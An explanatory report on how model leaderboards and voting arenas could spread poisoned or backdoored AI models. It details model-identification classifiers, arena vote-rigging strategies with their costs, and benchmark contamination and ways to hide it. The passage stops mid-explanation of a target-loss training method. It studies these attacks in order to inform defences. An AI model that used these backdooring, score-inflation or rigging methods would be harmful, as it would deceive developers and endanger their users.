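# Model leaderboards and voting arenas as a route for distributing compromised AI models

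## How rankings bring models to developers

A model leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models. Benchmark leaderboards rank models by their scores on fixed tests, and voting arenas rank them by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers. Developers consult both because they can try only a handful of the millions of models on model hubs, the sites that host model files for download. According to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*, the common purpose of these rankings is to find the best model for a particular use.

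Developers' reliance on rankings may also give an attacker a route to victims. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argued that security researchers had studied in great detail how to tamper with a model but had largely overlooked how the tampered model reaches users. They proposed that an attacker could use a leaderboard to distribute such a model, by getting it ranked near the top and relying on people who trust the ranking to spread it.

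A compromised model is one that someone has altered to harm the people who use it. The alteration can be in the files that contain the model or in the model's trained behavior. Some file formats can carry program code that runs when software opens them. A malicious file might copy the passwords stored on a developer's computer and send them to the attacker, while the model inside it answers every question normally. In a poisoned model, someone has trained the harmful behavior into the model itself, so its answers can cause harm without any malicious code. For example, one model that Suri and colleagues trained put a phishing link into its summaries of product reviews. If the behavior appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, the model has a backdoor.

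A scanner that searches files for code can miss a poisoned model because the model's files may contain only numbers and ordinary settings. Asking a model test questions will not reveal that one of its files steals passwords.

### Open weights, hubs and derivative models

The numbers in those files, often billions of them, are the model's weights. Training sets these weights, and they determine the model's answers. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) applies the term to any weights available on Hugging Face, the main model hub, regardless of the license or how little the developer discloses. "Open source" is a stricter label. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that people need data and code as well as weights to study and modify a system.

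The share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's own download logs. A developer who downloads a model today often cannot look up what data it was trained on, and a poisoned model whose maker discloses nothing would not stand out.

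The model hub Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and 3 million models when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026, according to Nvidia's chief executive in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Many of those models are derivatives, made by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new examples), attaching an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or quantizing it. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at four bits, which can decide whether a model fits on a laptop.

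The person who makes a derivative often has no connection with the original developer, and users do not seem to mind. Suri and colleagues counted 304,000 downloads in May 2025 for a quantized copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini that an individual had uploaded, compared with 316,000 for Microsoft's own version. Across all text-generation models on Hugging Face that month, derivatives accounted for about 83 million of 220 million downloads, or 38 percent. Fine-tuned models made up 22 percent of the total and quantized models 15 percent. Derivatives had a smaller share of downloads among image generators, at 14 percent, and image classifiers, at under 1 percent.

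Later counts show growth, though they split downloads differently. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 mainline language models, whose cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. It describes individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models as intermediaries with real influence over what typical users can run. Longpre and colleagues found that one such intermediary, the account lmstudio-community, which republishes models in quantized form, accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 was the most downloaded model of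 that year, accounted for 9.6 percent.

None of these figures is a count of people. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request for a model's files, so automated tests and bots inflate the numbers, especially for small models. But a company that copies a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day and still find old models accumulating downloads from outdated software that fetches them automatically. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman found that one small text-embedding model had the most downloads on the hub in July 2026, with 255.4 million, or 9.1 percent of the total for the 3,000 models he examined. The 83 million figure suggests that installing derivatives is normal, but it is a poor estimate of how many developers an attacker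 could reach.

### From upload to a developer's machine

Suppose a lab trains an eight-billion-parameter model, and a small company wants a model to summarize customer reviews on its own server. There are several parties between the lab and the company, and each accepts something without checking it.

The lab first creates a repository on the hub and uploads the weights, configuration files and a page describing the model. Anyone with an account can do the same. The hub has content rules but relies heavily on what uploaders disclose. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, and that in October 2026 it took down one that its maker had openly marketed for offensive hacking. Moderators have no such marketing to act on when an uploader hides a backdoor.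 Stokel-Walker also counted more than 6,500 models on the hub in July 2026 that were tagged as having had their safeguards removed. These models are not compromised in the sense used here, since users get what the label promises, but they suggest how routine it has become to download altered weights from an account known only by its username.

Next the model needs a score. On some benchmark leaderboards, the operator downloads the model and tests it on its own machines, so it has to trust that the uploader's files are safe to open. On others, the submitter runs the tests and reports the result, so the operator has to trust the submitter to be honest. MTEB, a leaderboard for embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning), lets people submit models along with scores they have already computed, according to Suri and colleagues. In a voting arena,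 the score comes from users' votes, so the operator has to trust the voters.

Leaderboard readers trust that the model in the table is the model they can download. The two can differ even without an attacker. In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the largest voting arena differed from the one on Hugging Face. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the arena's operator said Meta should have made clearer that the arena version was a "customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to add the downloadable version and publish its results.

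The company looking for a review summarizer may never see the leaderboard. News sites reprint the tables, colleagues mention models to each other, and Hugging Face has a page of trending models. Obscure makers can get onto that page. Hugging Face ranks individual users, as a group, fourth among the sources of new trending models. It also finds that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. An attacker would therefore not need to stay highly ranked for long.

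It is unclear how much a high rank increases downloads, which weakens the argument that leaderboards could spread compromised models. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users of open models choose the best one by default. Suri and colleagues point to Dolphin, a model without institutional backing that reached nearly 1.5 million downloads in May 2025. Dolphin shows that a model from outside the big labs can spread widely, but its download count does not show how much of that spread was due to its rank rather than word of mouth or its usefulness.

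Suppose the company chooses the lab's model, finds it too large for its server, and downloads a quantized copy that someone else uploaded. The company is now trusting a stranger instead of the lab, and the rank that started its search belongs to a different set of files. Suri and colleagues highlight that an attacker can take a trusted model, add harmful behavior, and republish it as an ordinary fine-tuned or quantized version, which users already expect to behave a little differently from the original. The attacker then benefits from the original model's rank.

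Finally, the company's software loads the files, usually with all the permissions of the account that runs it. Malicious code in the files can run as soon as they are loaded. A poisoned model does its damage later, when a request triggers it, and may harm the company's customers.

### How the two kinds of leaderboard work

A benchmark leaderboard gives every model the same questions and scores the answers by a fixed rule. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate documentation*, the Open ASR Leaderboard for speech recognition ranks models by their average word error rate, lowest first. Anyone with the test data can repeat the measurement, which is a major strength of the method. But openly available test data can also leak into training, and a model that has already seen the questions scores well from memory. This problem is known as contamination, and Hugging Face's introduction for users warns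 that many evaluations are "very easy to cheat, accidentally or not".

Voting arenas rank models by users' votes instead of a fixed answer key. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how this works on Chatbot Arena, the largest of them. A user submits a prompt, and the site sends it to two randomly selected models and shows their answers without names. The user votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names and adds the result to the ranking. Each prompt counts as an interaction, and it becomes a vote if the user records a preference. The ranking's reliability depends mostly on anonymity, since a voter who can tell which model wrote which answer can vote for a favorite regardless of quality.

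Votes come in pairs, and a ranking needs one number per model. Chatbot Arena gets from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a rating R and assumes that the gap between two ratings fixes the chance that one beats the other (leaving ties aside):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The 400 only sets the scale. It comes from the Elo ratings used in chess, and many people still call arena scores Elo scores. If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25, 10 raised to that power is about 0.56, and A's expected win rate is 1/1.56, or 64 percent.

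The software finds the ratings that would have made the recorded votes most probable. If model A has won 64 of 100 votes against model B, the software rates A 100 points higher. A third model, C, that has been compared only with B and won half of those votes gets the same rating as B, so its predicted chance of beating A is 36 percent. Each vote therefore slightly affects the ratings of models that were not part of it.

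Gaps at the top of a real arena are much smaller than 100 points. In the ranking for the third week of November 2026, which IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reprinted for Chinese readers, the leading model had 1,527 points and the tenth had 1,501. Under the formula, the leader would win about 54 percent of votes between the two. The models in places seven to ten were within two points of each other, which is less than the margins of error of three to nine points. Rank alone makes near-equal models look clearly ordered, and a modest change in the votes can move a model several places.

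### Which rankings are open to outsiders

Suri and colleagues surveyed 24 leaderboards for generative models and recorded how each ranked models, whether the evaluation data was public, and whether outsiders could submit a model. The counts below are tallied from their entries.

| Kind of leaderboard | Number | Evaluation data public | Open to submissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
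| Voting | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 24 | 17 | 13 | 12 |

On eight of the fifteen benchmark leaderboards, an outsider could train a model on the questions that determine its rank and then submit it. For arenas, "public" has a looser meaning, usually that voters write their own prompts or choose from a known set. The 24 rankings are not a complete list. Five of them come from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, one for each kind of model it ranks.

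The survey is also out of date. It lists Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, probably the best-known place to compare downloadable language models, as open to submissions, but it had already closed. The Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced its retirement in March 2025 and recommended Chatbot Arena as the "first port of call". Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models, and refers to it in the past tense in *Leaderboards and Evaluations*.

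Its replacement on the hub lets many more people contribute scores. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, which still labels the system a work in progress, says that each model's repository stores its own scores and that the hub collects them into a leaderboard on the page of each registered benchmark. According to EvalEval, a project that gathers evaluation records, model makers can report results for their own models and third parties can report results for other people's. A "verified" badge marks results from evaluations that ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard tool. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and a "community" badge marks proposals that the repository's owner has not yet accepted. A score with neither badge may rest only on the model maker's word, so developers who use these leaderboards should check the badge before considering the score.

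Chatbot Arena, by contrast, has grown. Now called Arena, after a period as LMArena, it reports more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. Its rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. The model must also be available to the public through downloadable weights, a paid programming interface (an API) or a consumer app, with a narrow exception for models within two weeks of release. Smaller arenas have also appeared, including Design Arena, where visitors judge websites, games and mobile apps blind. Rozier (2026), in *Web design*, reproduces 23 separate rankings from Design Arena.

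Arena's rule on access limits what an attacker could do with a top place there, because a model offered only through an API can rank as high as any other, but nobody can download it. Google and Anthropic held nine of the first ten places in the November ranking, and Arena's rules cite Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini app as examples of models that people reach through an API or a public service. The highest Chinese entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3, stood 22nd. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 stood 29th and 30th, and Stokel-Walker found altered copies of both on Hugging Face that month. A developer who needs weights to run in-house has to look further down the table or use a narrower ranking, such as one for speech or embedding models. An attacker distributing a model would compete there, against weaker models than the overall leaders.

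### Attackers and rank-seekers

Most people who try to raise a model's ranking mean no harm. A high rank brings customers and press. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warned that heavy reliance on a single leaderboard encourages providers to fit their models to it without really advancing the technology. Some of this is within the rules. Arena lets providers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and see the results privately before choosing what to publish.

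Suri and colleagues treat the rank-seeker as a special case of the attacker. In their formal description, an attacker trains a model toward several goals at once, including a good rank, general usefulness and the harmful behavior. If the weight on the harmful behavior is zero, the attacker becomes a developer who only wants to win. Both use the same methods to gain rank, so an inflated score is weak evidence of poisoning, and a defense that makes rank harder to fake works against both. They differ in what they want after the ranking appears. The rank-seeker wants people to know who made the model and has a reputation to lose if it misbehaves, while an attacker can use a disposable username and no longer needs the rank once enough people have installed the model.

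## Estimating how many votes move a model in an arena

A voting arena hides the models' names, so someone who wants to promote one model first has to recognize its answers. Otherwise, their votes would help its rivals as often as they help it. Once they can recognize the answers, they submit prompts until the model comes up, vote for it, and repeat.

The effort needed to raise a model's rank depends on how often the arena happens to show the model, how many extra wins it needs, and how well the attacker can recognize it. Researchers have measured recognition on real models, including a few answers from a live arena. They estimate rank changes in simulations by adding invented votes to a copy of an arena's records and recalculating the ranking.

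### Recognizing a model by its answers

The crudest method is to ask the model its name. This is little use on Chatbot Arena, which discards votes when a model's name appears in the conversation. Models also tend to name their family, such as Llama, rather than the exact version ranked.

Writing style is harder to filter out. A team from Google, Chatbot Arena and several universities collected answers from 22 models for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. For each prompt, they took 50 answers from a target model and 50 from a mix of the others, trained a simple classifier to separate them by word frequency, and tested it on unseen answers to the same prompt. On English prompts, the classifier was right 92 to 96 percent of the time for the seven models reported in detail, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using only the length of the answer,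 accuracy was 63 to 78 percent. Math problems, coding tasks and prompts in other languages generally separated the models better, and with well-chosen prompts accuracy exceeded 95 percent for most models.

Half of the answers in that test came from the target, but on a live site with 129 models, the target appears in fewer than 2 percent of interactions. A detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of the other interactions would raise about three false alarms for every correct identification. Votes cast on false alarms would be spread across other models, so they would probably waste the attacker's effort without helping any one rival much.

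Attackers who use an arena to distribute a compromised model have made the model themselves, which makes its answers easier for them to recognize. They can train a recognizable marker into it or use its internal probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its owner can see these numbers. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tested the use of probabilities on three open-weight models by checking how many words of an answer were among those to which the model assigned a high probability. This method recognized 91 to 100 percent of each model's own answers and correctly rejected 87 to 90 percent of the others.

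Detectors based on word counts are less accurate on newer models and more varied prompts. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on pairs of answers, one of them from a target model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4). A detector using word counts picked out the target's answer 63 to 89 percent of the time. The drop is probably due in part to the prompts, since the Google and Arena team had trained a separate classifier for each one. Cho and Kim then fine-tuned a small language model, partly on imitations of the target's answers so that it would learn finer differences, and it was right 89 to 100 percent of the time. It lost little accuracy when shown the answers without the prompt, so it was mostly recognizing how a model writes.

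Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained one classifier to tell 25 models apart and tested it on answers they had obtained from Chatbot Arena itself. They tested only three models this way, and the classifier named the right model for between 22 and 30 answers out of 30, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

Image arenas usually choose the prompts themselves, which seems to give them little protection even though attackers can't prepare prompts in advance. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 280 prompts from the image arena run by Artificial Analysis and generated 30 images per prompt with each of 22 models. They used existing software to turn each image into a list of numbers that captures its content and style, then averaged the lists for each model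 and prompt. They identified a new image by picking the model whose average for that prompt was closest. This was right 91 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for guessing. With only one reference image per model, it was still right about 62 percent of the time.

The same team reports 99 percent accuracy at deciding whether an image came from one chosen model. If all 22 models appear equally often, always answering "no" would be right about 95 percent of the time, so the result may be less impressive than it sounds. An attacker who could generate images only with their own model did worse. At one setting, they would miss 35 percent of that model's images and wrongly attribute 6 percent of other models' images to it.

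Closely related models were not much harder to tell apart. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, an earlier version of the work, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) identified 19 models with 87 percent accuracy and confused the large and medium sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 only about 3 percent of the time. A derivative model might therefore be distinguishable from its original, although they did not test copies fine-tuned by outsiders. They also did not estimate how many votes it would take to move an image model in the rankings. Each interaction would take more work than in a text arena, since the attacker has to generate reference images for every new prompt.

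### Why 3,000 votes can take 200,000 interactions

An attacker who can recognize a model still has to wait for it. Suppose an arena has K models and draws two at random for each prompt. There are K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs, and K − 1 of them include the target, so the chance of drawing it is

(K − 1) / (K(K − 1)/2) = 2/K

If an arena picks two of its K models at random for each interaction, the target model appears in 2/K of interactions. With 129 models, this is 1.55 percent, or about one interaction in 65. Casting N votes for the target therefore takes about N × K/2 interactions.

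The Google and Arena team applied this to about 1.67 million real votes from 477,000 users. Their simulated attacker recognized the target with 95 percent accuracy, voted for it whenever it appeared, and otherwise did not vote. The team recalculated the ranking as votes accumulated and recorded when the target reached each new place.

| Model | Move | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
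| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

For the 3,127 votes that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place, the formula predicts about 202,000 interactions, close to the simulated 206,000.

According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, moving a top model one place up or down takes fewer than 1,000 votes. The paper's detailed results for the top five models support this in six of eight cases. The exceptions are moving GPT-4o down from third to fourth, which took 3,125 votes, and moving GPT-4o mini up from fourth to third, which took 1,236. One of the numbers for GPT-4o mini may be a mistake, since the paper lists only 24,000 interactions for a number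 of votes that should take about 80,000.

GPT-4o was hard to move because it already had 77,509 votes. A rating summarizes a model's whole record, so new votes count for less as the record grows. Suppose a model has won half of 2,000 votes against opponents with the same rating. A hundred extra wins would raise its win rate to 52.4 percent and its rating by about 17 points. After 50,000 votes, the same wins would add less than one point. Models near the bottom of the simulated ranking had only a few thousand votes each. To rise a few places, they needed on average about 30 percent as many rigged votes as the top models did.

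An attacker whose detector sometimes misidentifies the target model needs only modestly more interactions. Lifting LLaMA 13B by 50 places took 80,000 interactions with a perfect detector and 100,000 with one that was 90 percent accurate. The totals were also similar whether the attacker abstained, voted at random or declared a tie when the target was absent. However, the published vote counts are close to 2/K times the interactions, so they seem to leave out votes cast on false alarms. A real attacker would probably cast more votes than the table shows.

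The 2/K rule also assumes that the arena shows every model equally often, but new models are shown more often so that they collect votes quickly. Zhao and colleagues observed this on October 13, 2024, when they sent 100 automated prompts to the live Chatbot Arena site, got past its bot checks, and recorded only ties to avoid favoring any model. Two versions of Yi-Lightning, a model family released two days later, gave a fifth of the answers, so each version had appeared in about one interaction in five. At that rate, an attacker could cast 1,000 votes for a model in 5,000 interactions instead of about 65,000.

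A hundred prompts is a small sample, and the extra exposure also brings in more honest votes. But an attacker with a new model knows when it will enter the arena, and at that point the model has few votes and appears often. The 206,000 interactions needed by an established model in fifth place are therefore a poor estimate of how many it would take to raise a new model's rank.

### Moving a model with votes on its rivals

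Someone who votes only when the target appears wastes more than 98 percent of their interactions in an arena of 129 models. Min and colleagues found a way to use those interactions, because a vote between two other models also slightly moves the target's rating.

If the target model, T, has past votes against a middling model, X, then a vote for X over a third model can raise T's rating as well as X's. T's old results against X look better once X is rated higher, so the software raises T slightly. A more direct way to move T up the ranking is to vote against the model just above it whenever that model appears, which lowers that model's rating.

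The simulated attacker therefore identifies both models in every interaction. A program calculates how each possible choice (a win for either model, a tie, or no vote) would change the gap between the target and the model ranked just above it, and the attacker makes the choice that most helps the target.

Min and colleagues first tried this under ideal conditions, where the attacker can see the models' names and has the full record of past votes. They used about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. The table shows the average number of places their target models gained, from an average starting rank of 92nd.

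| Interactions used | Voting only on the target | Voting on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

Min and colleagues call every interaction the attacker uses a "vote", even when the target is absent and the attacker abstains. Their 20,000 "votes" should therefore be compared with the 206,000 interactions that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the top in the Google and Arena team's results, not with the 3,127 votes.

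Voting on every pair looks less efficient when measured by places gained per recorded vote. Over 20,000 interactions, an attacker who votes only on the target would cast about 310 votes and gain five places, while one who votes on nearly every pair would cast close to 20,000 votes and gain ten. The second attacker gains twice as many places from the same number of prompts but leaves far more votes for the operator to examine.

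Voting on other pairs raised the target by five or six places even when the simulation never showed the target itself. With half of the model names hidden, the gain was four to six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes alongside the rigged ones reduced the gain by at most about one place. The extra exposure that new models get is therefore useful to this attacker but not essential.

The method was much weaker near the top. When Min and colleagues repeated the 20,000-interaction test on the 22 models from the Google and Arena study, the average gain was about two places, compared with about one for voting only on the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth. Min and colleagues write that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's rank. This may well be true where ratings are tightly packed, but that many votes are unlikely to put a model in the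 top three.

A more realistic case study used 25 models and about 23,000 votes on English prompts. The attacker had to identify the models with a classifier, did not know how the arena chose its pairs, and competed with other voters. The four targets rose by an average of five places with the stronger version of the method and three with a version that needs only the public ratings. Voting only on the target gained about two places, even when the attacker recognized it perfectly. Vicuna 7B, an old open-weight model, rose the most, from 21st to 12th.

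### Estimates from newer votes

Cho and Kim repeated the exercise on about 140,000 votes that the arena released in July 2025. Their target in fifth place was OpenAI's o3. An attacker who voted only for o3 needed 45,800 interactions and 1,618 votes to move it to first place. Also voting against the three models that started at the top reduced the interactions to 22,200 but raised the votes to 3,066. This second strategy is a simpler version of Min and colleagues' approach, since the attacker has to recognize only four models.

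Nearly all of that effort went into moving from second place to first. With votes against the leaders, o3 reached second after only 2,000 interactions but needed another 20,000 to reach first. Counting places can therefore be a misleading way to estimate the votes needed. The gap in points between neighboring models matters more, and it can vary a lot within a ranking.

Two of the other targets are closer to what someone distributing a model would use, because anyone can download them. DeepSeek V3 went from 15th to first in 59,600 interactions, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout went from 45th to first in 64,700. Llama 4 Scout started 30 places lower but needed only about 5,000 more interactions.

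These totals are far below the 206,000 from the earlier simulation, but arenas have not necessarily become easier to rig. The newer data has less than a tenth as many votes, so each rigged vote has more effect. It also covers fewer models, so the target model comes up more often. Cho and Kim say their numbers are relative evidence of risk and should not be read as estimates of what attacking a real arena would take. The comparison between voting strategies is more reliable than the totals because it holds the data fixed.

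To bring o3 to first place, an attacker who recognized models only by the number of characters in their answers needed 26,400 interactions, compared with 22,200 using the study's best text detector. The difference was larger for Llama 4 Scout, at 109,100 against 64,700. An operator who made answers harder to recognize would slow an attacker down, but these figures suggest the attack would still be possible even with a poor detector.

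### How a handful of votes can decide first place

Other research measures how much a ranking depends on individual votes, whoever cast them. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. Reversing only three votes was enough to change which model ranked first, as was removing five or adding nine.

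To find these votes, they estimated how much each one affected the gap between the models competing for first place. They then changed the votes with the largest effect and recalculated the ranking to confirm the result. When they changed 30 votes at random instead, the overall order barely moved. The small numbers are therefore a worst case for carefully chosen votes, and are not evidence that three careless users could overturn the ranking.

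In another study, removing less than 0.3 percent of ratings was enough to change the top model on most of the platforms examined, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The researchers attributed this to small gaps at the top of the rankings. They could also change the top team in a record of 109,892 NBA games by removing 17. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 24 removals for the same number of games, which suggests that their counts are not always the lowest possible.

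A swap between near-equal models may mean little, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test. Every rating has a margin of error, and they required the bottom of the overtaking model's margin to be above the top of its rival's. Across their datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average as a simple swap.

The 13-fold figure comes from boundaries that were below first place in most of the rankings. For the 57,477 votes, the boundary was between 22nd and 23rd place. Reversing a single vote swapped the two models there, but a statistically clear swap took 12 reversals. When votes were added instead, a swap took two or three, and a statistically clear one took between 26 and 39. Even the largest of these numbers is under 0.1 percent of the votes.

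An outsider can add votes, but reversing or removing other people's votes would require access to the arena's records. Adding votes was also the weakest method on some newer rankings. In Vision Arena, where people compare answers about images, reversing 25 of 29,849 votes changed the top model, but no selection of added votes did so within the researchers' limit of 5 percent of the data. In WebDev Arena, which ranks models on building websites, reversing 12 votes changed the top model, and again no selection of added votes within the limit did.

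Outsiders also cannot choose which models they see. With 64 models there are 2,016 possible pairs, so an attacker who needed nine votes on one particular pair would have to go through about 18,000 interactions on average, assuming the arena draws all pairs equally often. They would also have to recognize both models and know which votes would matter most without seeing the arena's latest records. Vote counts such as nine are therefore more relevant to someone inside the organization, or to an intruder who can edit its database.

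Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran one test that put the attacker closer to an outsider's position. Pairs arrived one at a time, and the attacker could skip each pair or decide its result. Moving a model across a chosen boundary took about 74 actions on average, compared with about 92 for the method of Min and colleagues. The attacker still knew the models' names, and the averages include small datasets, one of which has only 278 tennis matches.

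Rankings also move without any attacker. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10 percent of about 55,000 votes with random ones, to imitate users who click without reading. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, another fell five, and the third did not move. When the 10 percent were instead deliberate votes for the target model, all three rose at least four places. Careless votes add error in both directions, so a developer could not rely on them to promote a model.

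The operator's decisions can have larger effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its results from the set of 57,477 votes, 28 of the other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. An arena does something similar when it retires an old model and drops its votes. A sudden jump in rank is therefore weak evidence of rigging unless the operator can rule out ordinary causes like this.

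### From simulated votes to a live arena

All the rank changes above come from simulations, most of them on models from 2023 and 2024. Even the newest set of votes, from July 2025, is well over a year old. Chatbot Arena had collected about two million votes by October 2024 and has grown since. A model with a long voting record should be harder to move now than it was in the simulations, though a new model still starts with no votes.

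A few votes can still change a model's rank when ratings are close. By the same arithmetic as before, a model that has won half of 5,000 votes against equally rated opponents would need only about 30 extra wins to gain two points. No more than two points separated places seven to ten in the November 2026 ranking. This estimate is rough because it ignores honest votes arriving at the same time and assumes that the other ratings stay fixed. The published margins of error are a reason to ignore such a small change, but many people look only at the rank.

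The simulations also leave out most of an arena's defenses, such as limits on how often one person can vote. An attacker who needs 20,000 interactions would have to spread them over many accounts or a long period, and the ranking would keep changing in the meantime. Arenas also keep some details of how they choose pairs private, so an outsider cannot use a copy of the data to plan the attack reliably. The published counts are therefore probably closer to a lower limit for established models than to the number an attacker would really need.

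There is much less evidence of rigging on live arenas. In a note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, published in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". Chatbot Arena is in the best position to know, but its statement is almost two years old and covers only attempts it had noticed.

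Rigged votes can be hard to notice because honest people often disagree, so an attacker who votes for the weaker answer to an open-ended question would look much like an ordinary user with different taste. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to such questions on points such as organization and reasoning, with clear instructions and unlimited time. The students' agreement ranged from about −12 to 27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

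## Estimating how easily a benchmark score can be inflated

Benchmark leaderboards rank models by score rather than by votes, so an attacker has to raise the model's score. A score can rise without the model getting better if the model was trained on the questions, its maker misreports the results or publishes only the best of many attempts, or its answers fool the grader.

Benchmark scores are already being inflated, mostly without any intent to harm users. Contamination can be accidental, since developers train on vast amounts of web text, and some submitters cheat only to win. Investigators have documented cases of both kinds. These cases show that an attacker could inflate a score, but investigators have not linked any of them to compromised models.

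### Training on the test questions

Public test data usually comes with answers, and a submitter can add the questions and answers to a model's training data. The test sets are often small, so training on them costs very little. HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, has 164 problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, has 500. Suri and colleagues trained their poisoned text model on test questions and harmful examples at the same time.

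*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers showed each one a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the correct answers, although the prompt contained none of them. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting as wrong every question the model had reproduced.

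| Base model | Share of HumanEval recited | Average score | Average after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, fell from first to last after the correction. It had also recited 80 percent of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The correction is harsh because a model might have solved some of the recited questions anyway. ERNIE's real ability probably lies between the two averages. The recitation does not show whether Baidu trained on the tests deliberately.

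Accidental inflation is likely when a benchmark uses public material. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source projects that many model developers train on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which another model questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought almost impossible, partly because the tests checked for things the instructions never mentioned. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

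Output that contains hidden grading rules is another sign of contamination. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, asks for a piece of four-part harmony. *Benchleaking* prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions for this task, and the output included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden test. When the model solved tasks normally, its output included such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so a few may be reasonable guesses.

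Someone who wants to hide contamination probably can. Searching training data for copies of test questions misses paraphrases and datasets derived from the test, according to work cited in *BAITBENCH* (2026), and leaderboard operators rarely have the training data. Other detectors look for signs of memorization in the model itself, but *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a brief round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can hide most of those signs. So although a model reciting the test set is strong evidence of contamination, a clean result is only weak evidence that there is none. Keeping the test set private would stop submitters from training on the questions, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that there are other ways to raise a score.

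### Aiming for a chosen rank

An attacker with the test data does not have to aim for a perfect score. Training normally reduces a model's loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the correct ones. Suri and colleagues warn that a suspiciously low loss on the test could lead someone to inspect the model. Their attacker instead picks a target loss and trains the model to reduce this quantity:

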